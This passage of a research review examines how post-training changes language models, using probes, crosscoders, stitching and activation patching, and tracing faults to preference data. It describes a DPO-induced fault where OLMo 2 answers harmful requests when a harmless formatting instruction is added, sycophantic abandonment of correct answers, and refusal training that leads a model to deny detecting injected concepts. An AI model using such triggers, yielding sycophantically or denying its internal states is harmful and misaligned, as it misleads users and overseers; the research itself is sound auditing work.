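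All of these tests define "natural" as similar to the parent. But ordinary post-training can change a model's internal directions considerably, as the Olmo 3 checkpoints show. A model organism that stays close to its parent is less damaged, but it doesn't necessarily resemble a model that acquired the same fault during ordinary training. The link between general ability and detection is only a correlation, found in models of one to two billion parameters.

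### Uncertain ancestry in community models

Methods that compare a variant with its parent depend on identifying the parent correctly. AuditBench documents the parent, but community models often come with little more than a name and a short description. The mistake about VibeThinker-3B happened even though its developers had published a technical report.

Merged models have several parents. If someone averages the weights of a medical model and a role-play model, the difference between the result and either parent reflects both kinds of training. The source of the training data can also be unclear. Xu and colleagues describe the models that generated VibeThinker-3B's reasoning traces only as strong teacher models, so nobody outside the company can check whether a behavior came from one of them.

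Architecture rarely shows which model a variant was tuned from, because models in one family often have the same number of layers and the same vocabulary. Comparing weights is more informative. Minder and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained versions, so the candidate with the most similar weights is the most likely parent. This comparison is less reliable after long further training or when the candidates are very similar to each other.

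Comparing a model with the wrong parent matters less when the effect is large. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the agent did about as well when it compared an organism with the base model instead of the organism's actual parent, because the traces were so strong. But choosing the wrong parent could create or hide a difference of a few points in unsafe rate.

Even a model's correct name may not identify its exact weights, because the owner of an online repository can replace the files. Latif and colleagues did not record which revision of VibeThinker-3B they used, so anyone repeating their experiment exactly would need their stored copy or its revision identifier.

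## Comparing the internal workings of variants

When post-training changes a model's answers, it may have changed what the model computes about its input, or only how the model turns that information into an answer. Researchers cannot tell which from the answers alone, but comparing the model's internal states before and after post-training can help. These comparisons also test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which suggests that the post-trained model still represents what the earlier model did and mainly expresses it differently.

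### Four methods that rely on shared ancestry

A language model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position at every layer. Attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the state at the last position. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. "Reading out" the information refers to the model's computation at those positions.

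In *probe transfer*, a researcher trains a probe on one variant's activations and applies it unchanged to the other's. If post-training changed only how the model reads out information, the probe should work equally well on both variants at the text's token positions. It might still fail at the last position, where the model forms its answer.

A *crosscoder* compares many concepts at once. It is a small network that learns one dictionary of features from both variants' activations on the same text. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be those activations at one position. The crosscoder computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and rebuilds both activations from it:

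$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(E_A h_A+E_B h_B+b),\qquad \hat h_A=D_A f+c_A,\qquad \hat h_B=D_B f+c_B$$

The crosscoder learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the errors in the rebuilt activations, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one token. Each feature has a column in $D_A$ and another in $D_B$. Both variants use the feature if both columns are long, but if one column's length is close to zero, only the variant with the longer column uses it.

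If post-training changed only the readout, the variants would share the features active on the text, and any features found only in the assistant would appear at the question or the chat template. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues (2026) suggesting that much of what chat fine-tuning adds is concentrated at the template's tokens. The penalty can distort such results by shrinking a column to zero when the feature is of little use in that variant, making a concept seem missing from a model that has it.

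*Model stitching* runs the first $\ell$ layers of one variant and passes their output to the remaining layers of the other. This works without an adapter because both variants started from the same weights. If post-training changed only the final step, in which the model converts a finished judgement into a word, the variant that supplies the upper layers should determine the answer. Stitching is a less clean test of the broader idea of reading-out, because the positions after the text draw on the text at every layer, including the early ones.

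*Activation patching* can separate the text from the positions after it. The researcher runs one variant, the donor, on a prompt and stores its states after some layer. The other variant, the recipient, then processes the same prompt, but at chosen positions the researcher replaces its states with the donor's before the remaining layers run. If only the reading-out changed, exchanging the states of the text should make no difference, and exchanging those after it should transfer the whole change. For any measurement $m$ of the answers, the transferred share is

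$$\text{share}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

The share can be zero halfway through the network even if the text's states matter, because the later positions have already attended to the recipient's own states for the text in all the layers below. Stitching is the same operation as patching every position at once, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

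### Recognizing text written by AI

Laubrock applied three of these methods, all but crosscoders, to the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. He tested the base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 at two sizes, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Apertus's developers have now published a base model and stage checkpoints.

The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model can have memorized them. He asked each model whether a human or an AI had written the text and compared the model's probabilities for the two answer words.

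He measured how well a score separates the two kinds of text with $d'$, a quantity from signal detection theory:

$$d'=\sqrt2\;z(\text{AUROC})$$

The function $z$ converts a probability into units of the standard normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 corresponds to chance, and a $d'$ of 1 to an AUROC of 0.76. A negative $d'$ means that AI texts look less AI-like to the model than human texts do.

| $d'$ for separating AI from human texts | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbook summaries |
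|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal states (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of the base models (range) | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −0.12 to +1.64 |
| Answers of the final models (range) | −0.81 to +0.28 | −1.01 to +0.07 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The probes detected the information easily, but most of the answers were near chance or below it. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain the negative values, because it would shift the preference equally for every text and leave the order of the texts unchanged.

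Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model at chance, this drop would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. On identical prompts, $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average fell in all six families, though only slightly in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar averages, but $d'$ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore a tendency across models and texts, and predicting it for a particular model would be risky.

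These values describe graded preferences rather than the answers a user would see. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a change in $d'$ could leave nearly every visible answer unchanged.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on the textbook summaries occurred during SFT. Apertus fell from +0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there through three later stages. Placing sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped both base and post-trained models in most conditions but did not close the gap between them, so the post-trained models were not simply missing information that a few examples could supply.

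Post-training also changed how the models used a stated proportion of AI texts. If the prompt raises that proportion from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds for "AI" should rise by $\ln(0.8/0.2)-\ln(0.2/0.8)=\ln 16\approx2.77$ nats for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six final models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, more than the ideal. Part of this difference arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Yao and colleagues found the same growth in confidence in their tests of sycophancy.

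### Where post-training changed the judgement

Probe transfer nearly matched the prediction of the reading-out account. When Laubrock moved probes between a base model and its final version, they lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at the text positions. At the last position, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

Most probes for the newspaper and textbook texts had the highest score the test could register, which makes the small loss at the text positions less informative. Only the chat messages left room for a real loss, and the largest loss there was 0.16. A probe also measures only a single direction, so it may miss many other changes. The text states of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus were almost unchanged on a broader measure of similarity, but those of the Gemma 3 models were noticeably different.

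In four of the six families, even new probes trained on the final model did worse at the last position than probes on the base model, for at least one kind of text. Post-training therefore reduced the information available at that position and also changed how the model used it.

Stitching together layers from the base and SFT models ruled out a change confined to the final layers. In Apertus, combining the base model's first 8 layers with the SFT model's remaining 24 gave a score of +0.59 on the textbook summaries, at least as good as the base model's. The reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

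However, stitched models can behave in ways that neither parent does. Putting only the first SFT layer of Apertus under the base model's other layers gave +0.73, better than either parent. Six of the 18 Apertus combinations scored reliably outside the range between their parents. The same stitching barely changed the results of a test about factual statements, but the models did well on that test, while their textbook judgements were near chance and easily reordered by small changes. On the chat messages, using early layers from the base model removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but using 8 early SFT layers did not produce it. The stitching results show that early weights matter, but not exactly where the model's judgement changes.

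Patching located the change more precisely. The table gives $d'$ on the textbook summaries after an exchange at layer 16.

| Recipient | Donor | No exchange | Text positions | Positions after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus SFT | Base | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
| Apertus base | SFT | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | Base | −0.50 | No clear change | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 base | SFT | −0.12 | No clear change | −0.61 |

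Halfway through both networks, exchanging the text's internal states had almost no effect, while exchanging the states after it transferred the whole difference or more. The text states carried none of the change at any layer of OLMo 2. In Apertus, they carried about a quarter to a half of it in one direction of exchange and up to 64% in the other, at various layers up to the twelfth. The states of the instruction before the text also carried part of the change in the lower layers of both models. Post-training mainly altered how later positions use the text, but in Apertus it also altered the early processing of the text.

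### Negated statements

The authorship texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock added a test that others can repeat. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every base model, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly. The table gives $d'$ for the models' answers, with a maximum of 4.54.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
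|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | Unpublished | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | Unpublished | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | Unpublished | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models, the opposite of its usual effect on authorship. The Gemma base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two answer words, so their low scores are less reliable. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 already answered well before post-training, which made Olmo 3 somewhat worse.

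Stitching traced the improvement in Apertus and OLMo 2 mainly to layers 9 to 16. Patching then showed that the improvement arose in two different ways. In OLMo 2, Laubrock inserted only the SFT model's states for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12. On the 100 pairs of statements in this test, $d'$ rose from 0.34 to 2.59, compared with 3.09 for the full SFT model. The patch therefore reproduced $(2.59-0.34)/(3.09-0.34)\approx 82\%$ of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use the improved representation without further training.

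The corresponding share never exceeded 23% in Apertus, 45% in Gemma 3 12B or 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the improvement by about the middle of the network. The OLMo 2 result held when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, regardless of the task, which is hard to describe as a change in how the model reads information out.

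### What probes cannot prove about use

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can find information in the activations, but not that the model computed that information or uses it. Laubrock therefore bases his claim about reading-out on stitching and patching.

One of his comparison classifiers, which saw only word frequencies, separated the chat messages with a $d'$ of 1.73, better than the typical probe on a model's internal states. Another, a probe on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each word before any processing), reached 1.48. Since word choice alone is enough to separate the messages, the models may have formed no judgement about authorship.

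A probe can also find a direction that is specific to one kind of text. Probes trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. A model that scores below chance may be consistently applying a rule that works for news but gives wrong answers on chats, rather than misreading a general sense of authorship.

The perfect probe scores on negated statements have a different weakness. Every statement in that set contains a "not", so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and labelling matching pairs as false. It could do this without finding a state in which the model had combined the fact with the negation. Consistent with this, probes trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), and in the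 right order after SFT (+0.69 and +3.05). SFT may have taught these models to apply the "not", rather than to output an answer they had already computed. Training one probe on plain and negated statements together would help to decide between these explanations.

Interventions on activations also have limits, because a direction that changes the answer may not be one the model normally uses, as with the persona vectors. The evidence is stronger when a probe and an intervention agree, provided that random directions of the same size have less effect on the answer.

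### Adding 2,000 judgements to the training data

Post-training improved one judgement and harmed the other, so Laubrock searched the SFT data for examples of each task. In the OLMo 2 mixture, he found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge who had written a text. His keyword search could have missed some examples, and the link between the training examples and the change in performance is only a correlation.

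He then changed the data himself by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT mixture, using LoRA adapters and three seeds per condition. Some runs also included 1,994 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text, with either correct or random labels. The table gives $d'$ for the answers.

| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Random labels | Official SFT model |
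|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

About 2,000 correct examples greatly improved the answers on news and textbook texts, including texts by AI models that had written none of the training examples. The same examples made the answers on chat messages worse than chance. In a further control, the same number of unrelated yes-or-no judgements about the same texts had neither effect.

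He could predict the pattern of the model's failure on chats. He trained a probe on the untouched base model to recognize AI-written news, then applied it to each chat message. The fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores after training with correct labels, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news predicted the answers less well (0.32). Fine-tuning seems to have connected the model's answer to features that the base model already computed for news, and the model then relied on them in chats, where they were misleading.

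The experiment doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 assistant. The runs without added judgements, which used about 2% of the original conversations, did not reproduce it. The decline could come from data in the other 98%, or from the official training having updated all the weights instead of only an adapter.

### Sycophancy heads shared by a base model and its assistant

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared single components across variants. Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, arranged identically in the base model and the assistant, so a researcher can examine the same head in both.

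The team used science and medicine questions that a model answered correctly unless the prompt suggested a wrong answer. They patched between two prompts within one model, rather than between variants. They took one attention head's output at the last position of the prompt without the suggestion and inserted it into the run with the suggestion. They measured the head's role by how much of the model's preference for the right answer this restored.

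Two groups of heads mattered in the assistant. Heads before layer 17 brought the suggestion to the last position, and later heads retrieved the answer. To separate the groups, the team used a third prompt in which no one stated an opinion but the letters of two options were swapped. The late heads still mattered with this prompt, but the early ones generally did not. On questions chosen because the suggestion had worked, replacing the output of four early heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

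The team then repeated the analysis on the base model. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. Two unrelated sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average, so the mechanism existed before post-training.

The late heads were about equally strong in both models. The assistant's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison probably overstates the growth, because heads chosen for their strength in the assistant are more likely to have measured high there by chance. Across all early heads, a head's effect in the assistant rose by 1.33 for each unit of its effect in the base model.

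The base model also received a somewhat different test. It had no chat template, and the prompt stated "The answer is (B)" as a plain fact instead of giving a user's belief. Chen and colleagues used the same wording for the assistant to keep the comparison fair. The two models therefore share a way of responding to a claim in the prompt, not necessarily to a user's belief. This agrees with the behavioural finding that base models already give weight to such claims and that post-training often increases that weight.

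The comparison covers one model family and one form of pressure. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the assistant relied on a largely different set of early heads, several of which seemed to suppress its original answer. The team did not look for these heads in the base model, which is unfortunate because a bare objection produced one of the clearest differences between base models and assistants in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

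### Detecting an injected concept

Some behaviour appears only after post-training. Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. If such reports are reliable, auditors might one day ask a model about its internal states. Lindsey used Claude variants whose weights Anthropic has not published, so outsiders cannot repeat the injections or check which stage of training produced the ability.

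In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. They scored each model by its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. The Gemma 3 27B base model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, which gives it a score of about zero. The assistant Google built on it scored 38.2 percentage points.

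For Olmo 3.1 32B, the team tested the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. The SFT model scored −11.5 and the DPO model +9.8. The team then trained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs from the published Olmo data, or on parts of those pairs.

| Training applied to the SFT checkpoint | Detection minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
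| DPO with randomly assigned preferences | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected responses swapped | −21.8 |

The gain came from the contrast between better and worse responses, since imitating the better ones alone did not produce it. Removing any one subject, such as safety or mathematics, from the preference data still left a gain of at least 8.3 points. Applying DPO to the base model without SFT also produced a gain of 8.4 points.

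The model's ability to detect an injection and name the right concept remained weak. It did both in 7.0% of trials after the team's DPO, compared with 4.6% after SFT on the preferred responses. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from answering "no" when nothing was injected. This is part of detection, but a more modest achievement than the total score suggests.

Their DPO also worked poorly on the Gemma 3 27B base model, where it reached +4.6 points at best, against +38.2 for Google's assistant. The team used small adapters, Olmo's preference pairs and no SFT stage, and any of these could explain the shortfall. Google has not published the intermediate checkpoints or data that might show what produced the rest of its assistant's gain. DPO can create some ability to detect injections, but it may not be the main source of that ability in Gemma.

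Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Gemma. They found features that are most active without an injection and that push the model towards "no". An injection suppresses these features, so the model can answer "yes". The pattern was much weaker in the base model, though they describe the circuit as absent there in the abstract. They chose the features for their effect in the assistant, so a base model that used other features for a similar purpose would appear to lack the mechanism.

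Training a model to refuse seems to hide part of its ability to detect injections. When the team removed the direction associated with refusal from the Gemma assistant, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a moderate injection strength, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training can therefore help build an ability and also train the model to deny having it.

### Weighing the superficial alignment hypothesis

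The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest on factual knowledge. Laubrock also tested plain statements about diverse facts, and post-training changed the results little. In OLMo 2, $d'$ went from 1.79 to 1.84 for the answers and from 2.15 to 2.05 for the probe. The late heads that retrieve answers in Llama 3.1 hardly changed either. The authorship probes support the hypothesis less than they seem to, because they mostly found information that was already in the words.

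These results conflict with the claim that alignment only teaches a model which format to use. Neither judging a negated statement correctly nor detecting whether a concept was injected is a matter of format. The changes also extended beyond the last layers, and in OLMo 2 they affected the representation of the statement itself.

A supporter could reply that post-training only selects among ways of processing a text that the model learned in pretraining. The news experiment supports this reply, because the fine-tuned model appears to have used features that its base model already had. But if "format" covers how a model interprets a question, which evidence it uses and how much weight it gives to a claim in the prompt, the hypothesis rules out very little. Laubrock calls his results partial support and limits that support to the representation of the text.

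The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that post-training adds little factual knowledge and often reuses mechanisms from pretraining, but can substantially change which judgements a model gets right. The evidence about model internals comes from models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and mostly from short answers. It does not cover the effect of long reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues found that more post-training data kept improving results on this kind of task.

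## Retraining from a published checkpoint with changed data

Most explanations of stage differences so far rest on a match between what a model does and what its training data contain. Researchers can test such an explanation directly when the developer has published the checkpoint from before the stage, the stage's data and the training code. They start from the SFT checkpoint, change one part of the preference data, run DPO again, and compare the new model with one trained on the original data. In the notation used earlier for training stages, changing the data from $D$ to $D'$ has this effect on a measurement $m$:

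$$\Delta=m\big(T(\theta_{\text{SFT}};D',L,h,s')\big)-m\big(T(\theta_{\text{SFT}};D,L,h,s)\big)$$

Both runs of the training procedure $T$ use the same starting weights, objective $L$ and settings $h$, so any difference between the two models must come from the altered data or from chance (the seeds $s$ and $s'$). Neighbouring published checkpoints, however, differ by a whole training stage.

The model trained on the original data should be a fresh run, not the developer's official checkpoint. Outsiders often train with newer software or on other hardware, and without a fresh run they could mistake the effects of the software or hardware for the effect of the changed data.

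### Compliance triggered by a formatting instruction

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used this design to trace a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refuses certain harmful requests almost every time. The DPO checkpoint also refuses them, but when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, it complies in about 7% of samples. The 32B model complies in 25%. Ordinary users add such instructions all the time, but safety tests usually leave them out and would miss the fault.

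The measurements use 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 100 responses per prompt. GPT-5 mini rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100, and ratings above 50 counted as harmful. A human annotator agreed with the label for 90.6% of 500 responses. The average can hide large differences between prompts. In one published example, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 samples when the prompt included the formatting instruction and in none when it didn't.

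This fault was unintentional. Ai2 collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and a random other one became the rejected response. For some harmful requests, this process labeled an answer that complied as preferred and a refusal as rejected.

Szablewski and colleagues, by contrast, reran DPO on a smaller OLMo 2 model after planting quirks in 1.2% to 2.4% of the preference data, so they know which pairs carry the quirks. When a fault is accidental, researchers have to retrain the model to find out whether they have identified the pairs that caused it.

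### From a change in behaviour to training pairs

The tracing method compares directions in the model's activations. Take a prompt $p$ to which the SFT checkpoint gives the response $r_0$ and the DPO checkpoint the response $r_1$. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the SFT checkpoint's average activation over the tokens of $r$ when it reads $p$ followed by $r$. The *behaviour-change vector* is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0)$$

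For a preference pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, preferred response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, the *datapoint vector* is

$$v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

It estimates the direction in which DPO on that pair pushes the model. Sun and colleagues averaged the same kind of difference over a whole data set to predict changes in values. Xiao and Aranguri keep the pairs separate and score each one by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

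$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. In two dimensions, if the behaviour-change vector is (3, 4), a pair with the vector (6, 8) scores 1, a pair with (4, −3) scores 0, and a pair with (−3, −4) scores −1. Training on a pair should strengthen the behaviour if its score is high and weaken it if its score is strongly negative.

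To obtain one vector for the fault, they had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful requests, kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction, and averaged the behaviour-change vectors for those requests at layer 20. Adding this *probing vector* to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% when the prompt contained a formatting instruction, and had little effect otherwise. The vector therefore represents something more specific than a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

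### How much clustering found unprompted

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for cannot select such prompts. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also chose user prompts and preference pairs at random and computed the cosine for every combination, giving a grid with one row per prompt and one column per pair. They ordered the rows and columns by Ward's method, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Blocks of high cosines then indicate prompts and pairs that share a direction of change.

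One block reflected formatting, with the DPO checkpoint using about six times as many bold markers as the SFT checkpoint. Another reflected longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered, and pairs whose preferred response complied. Similar blocks appeared in other random samples. In Olmo 3 7B, the procedure identified role-play prompts on which the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO.

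The paper presents the formatting fault as a discovery of this method, but the web version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is more cautious. In it, Xiao and Aranguri say they first noticed the fault because some LMSYS prompts had an unusual format, and they don't claim that clustering alone would find it again. The relevant blocks mix prompts that contain formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests, and a person has to read them to see what they have in common. Clustering did reveal, without a prior hint, that DPO had made the model comply with more harmful requests, but it is doubtful that it would have led anyone to the trigger.

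### Removing or switching 30,000 pairs

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 preference pairs and retrained from the SFT checkpoint, either without the top-ranked pairs or with their preferred and rejected responses switched. They compared their ranking with two others. LESS, a gradient-based method, estimates a pair's influence from the change it would make to the weights during training. The other ranking used an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, to rate the harmfulness of both responses, and ordered pairs by how much more harmful the preferred response was. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% after a run on the unchanged data.

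| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient-based | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs (8% of the data) selected by the probing-vector ranking cut the harmful rate by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs made little difference. The ranking therefore found pairs that contribute to the fault, which comparing the published checkpoints could not have shown.

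It is less certain that the probing vector ranks pairs better than the other methods. The LLM judge reached 3.48% by removing only 3,000 pairs, not far from what the probing vector achieved by removing ten times as many. The reported margins of error, at most about half a point, cover differences between test prompts but not between training runs. Results from the three random removals, which give a rough idea of how much runs differ, span 1.5 points, twice the gap between the probing vector and the LLM judge at 30,000 removals.

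Part of the benefit of switching also does not depend on the ranking. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate from 7.63% to 4.96%, nearly half of the drop achieved with the probing vector. The rate presumably fell because contradictory labels weaken everything DPO teaches.

They also looked for source models that had written unusually many of the top-ranked preferred responses, and removed every pair that contained a response from the four worst. The harmful rate fell to 2.33%, and to 1.17% with a variant that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and takes the highest score. These removals were much larger, since the variant's four models, which included GPT-4o, had written the preferred response in about a quarter of all pairs. Each ranking method picked a different set of four models and all of the sets helped, so it is unclear how much the exact choice of models matters.

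### Side effects and the price of attribution

| Training data | Harmful responses (%) | GSM8K, mathematics | IFEval, exact instructions | XSTest, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Near 0 | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs switched | 1.66 | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
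| 30,000 random pairs switched | 4.96 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Removing the pairs preserved the gains in mathematics and instruction following. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 2.4 points, but each refusal rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and removing random pairs had a similar effect. Switching the pairs' labels lowered GSM8K scores by about 4 points and raised these refusals further. Switching the labels of random pairs did the same, so the drop comes from reversing so many labels and not from the particular pairs.

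Ranking the full data set with the probing vector took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. The gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost about $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts that the first two methods used. As the paper describes it, both checkpoints answered each of the 8,000 requests 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without one, which makes 3.2 million responses for GPT-5 mini to score. The LLM judge scored about 757,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response the search would have cost roughly $2,000. The comparison between the probing vector and the gradient-based method is fair because both used the same prompts, but for a single behaviour the LLM judge was probably the cheapest of the three.

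### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A behaviour can also come from preference data without depending on particular pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reran the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct to find out why that stage makes the model give up correct answers. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every tested model answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections that didn't name an alternative. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR barely changed the rate.

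The preference data for this stage mainly combine the Qwen pairs described earlier (Qwen3 32B preferred over Qwen3 0.6B) with GPT-judged pairs, whose responses came from a pool of 23 models. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the official increase. When the team swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both Qwen runs used the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the preference caused the difference.

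The team then had other models write responses to the same prompts and trained 15 more models on them. Let $s_C$ be the rate at which the model that wrote the preferred responses gives up correct answers on this test, and $s_R$ the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones. The trained model's own rate rose with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, which accounted for 76% of the variation. Blank and colleagues derive this quantity from the DPO loss. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the response. Qwen3 32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B on this test, so $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ is about 3.1 when Qwen3 32B writes the preferred responses and −3.1 when the labels are switched.

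The yes-or-no model of DPO discussed earlier makes nearly the same prediction, because log-odds and log-probabilities are close when rates are low. That prediction failed for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 Think, so the rule doesn't hold for every trait. Larger writers were also usually more sycophantic, so the ratio partly tracks the gap in ability between the two writers. The trained model may be learning to respond as a large model does, which includes readily accepting corrections.

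The preference pairs contain almost no sycophancy. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and a keyword search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. A judge model found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of preferred and 6.4% of rejected responses. When only one of the two responses accepted a false premise, it was the preferred response just 10.6% of the time. Imitation doesn't explain the increase in sycophancy either, since SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other objectives that also contrast good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

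Blank and colleagues applied Xiao and Aranguri's ranking to this behaviour and removed up to 60,000 pairs, with little effect. They also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs are enough to reach the official model's rate, so the pairs left after removal may have been enough to produce the behaviour. The formatting fault in OLMo 2 depended heavily on a minority of pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal. In the Olmo 3 data, nearly every pair seems to contribute a little to the behaviour, so a ranking cannot isolate a small group of pairs responsible for it.

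They suggest using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the responses, or using a judge that selects from a large pool of models. The first option could lower benchmark performance, because DPO's gains in Olmo 3 depended on the contrast between strong and weak models. Ettinger and colleagues found that merely using better models to write the responses brought no improvement.

### The apparent conflict over preference training

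Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both saw sycophancy under objections fall slightly with DPO in Tülu 3 and rise in Olmo 3, although Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models write new responses to the Tülu 3 prompts and reran DPO, the rate rose to more than twice that of the SFT checkpoint. Whether preference training increases this kind of sycophancy therefore depends on the source of the responses.

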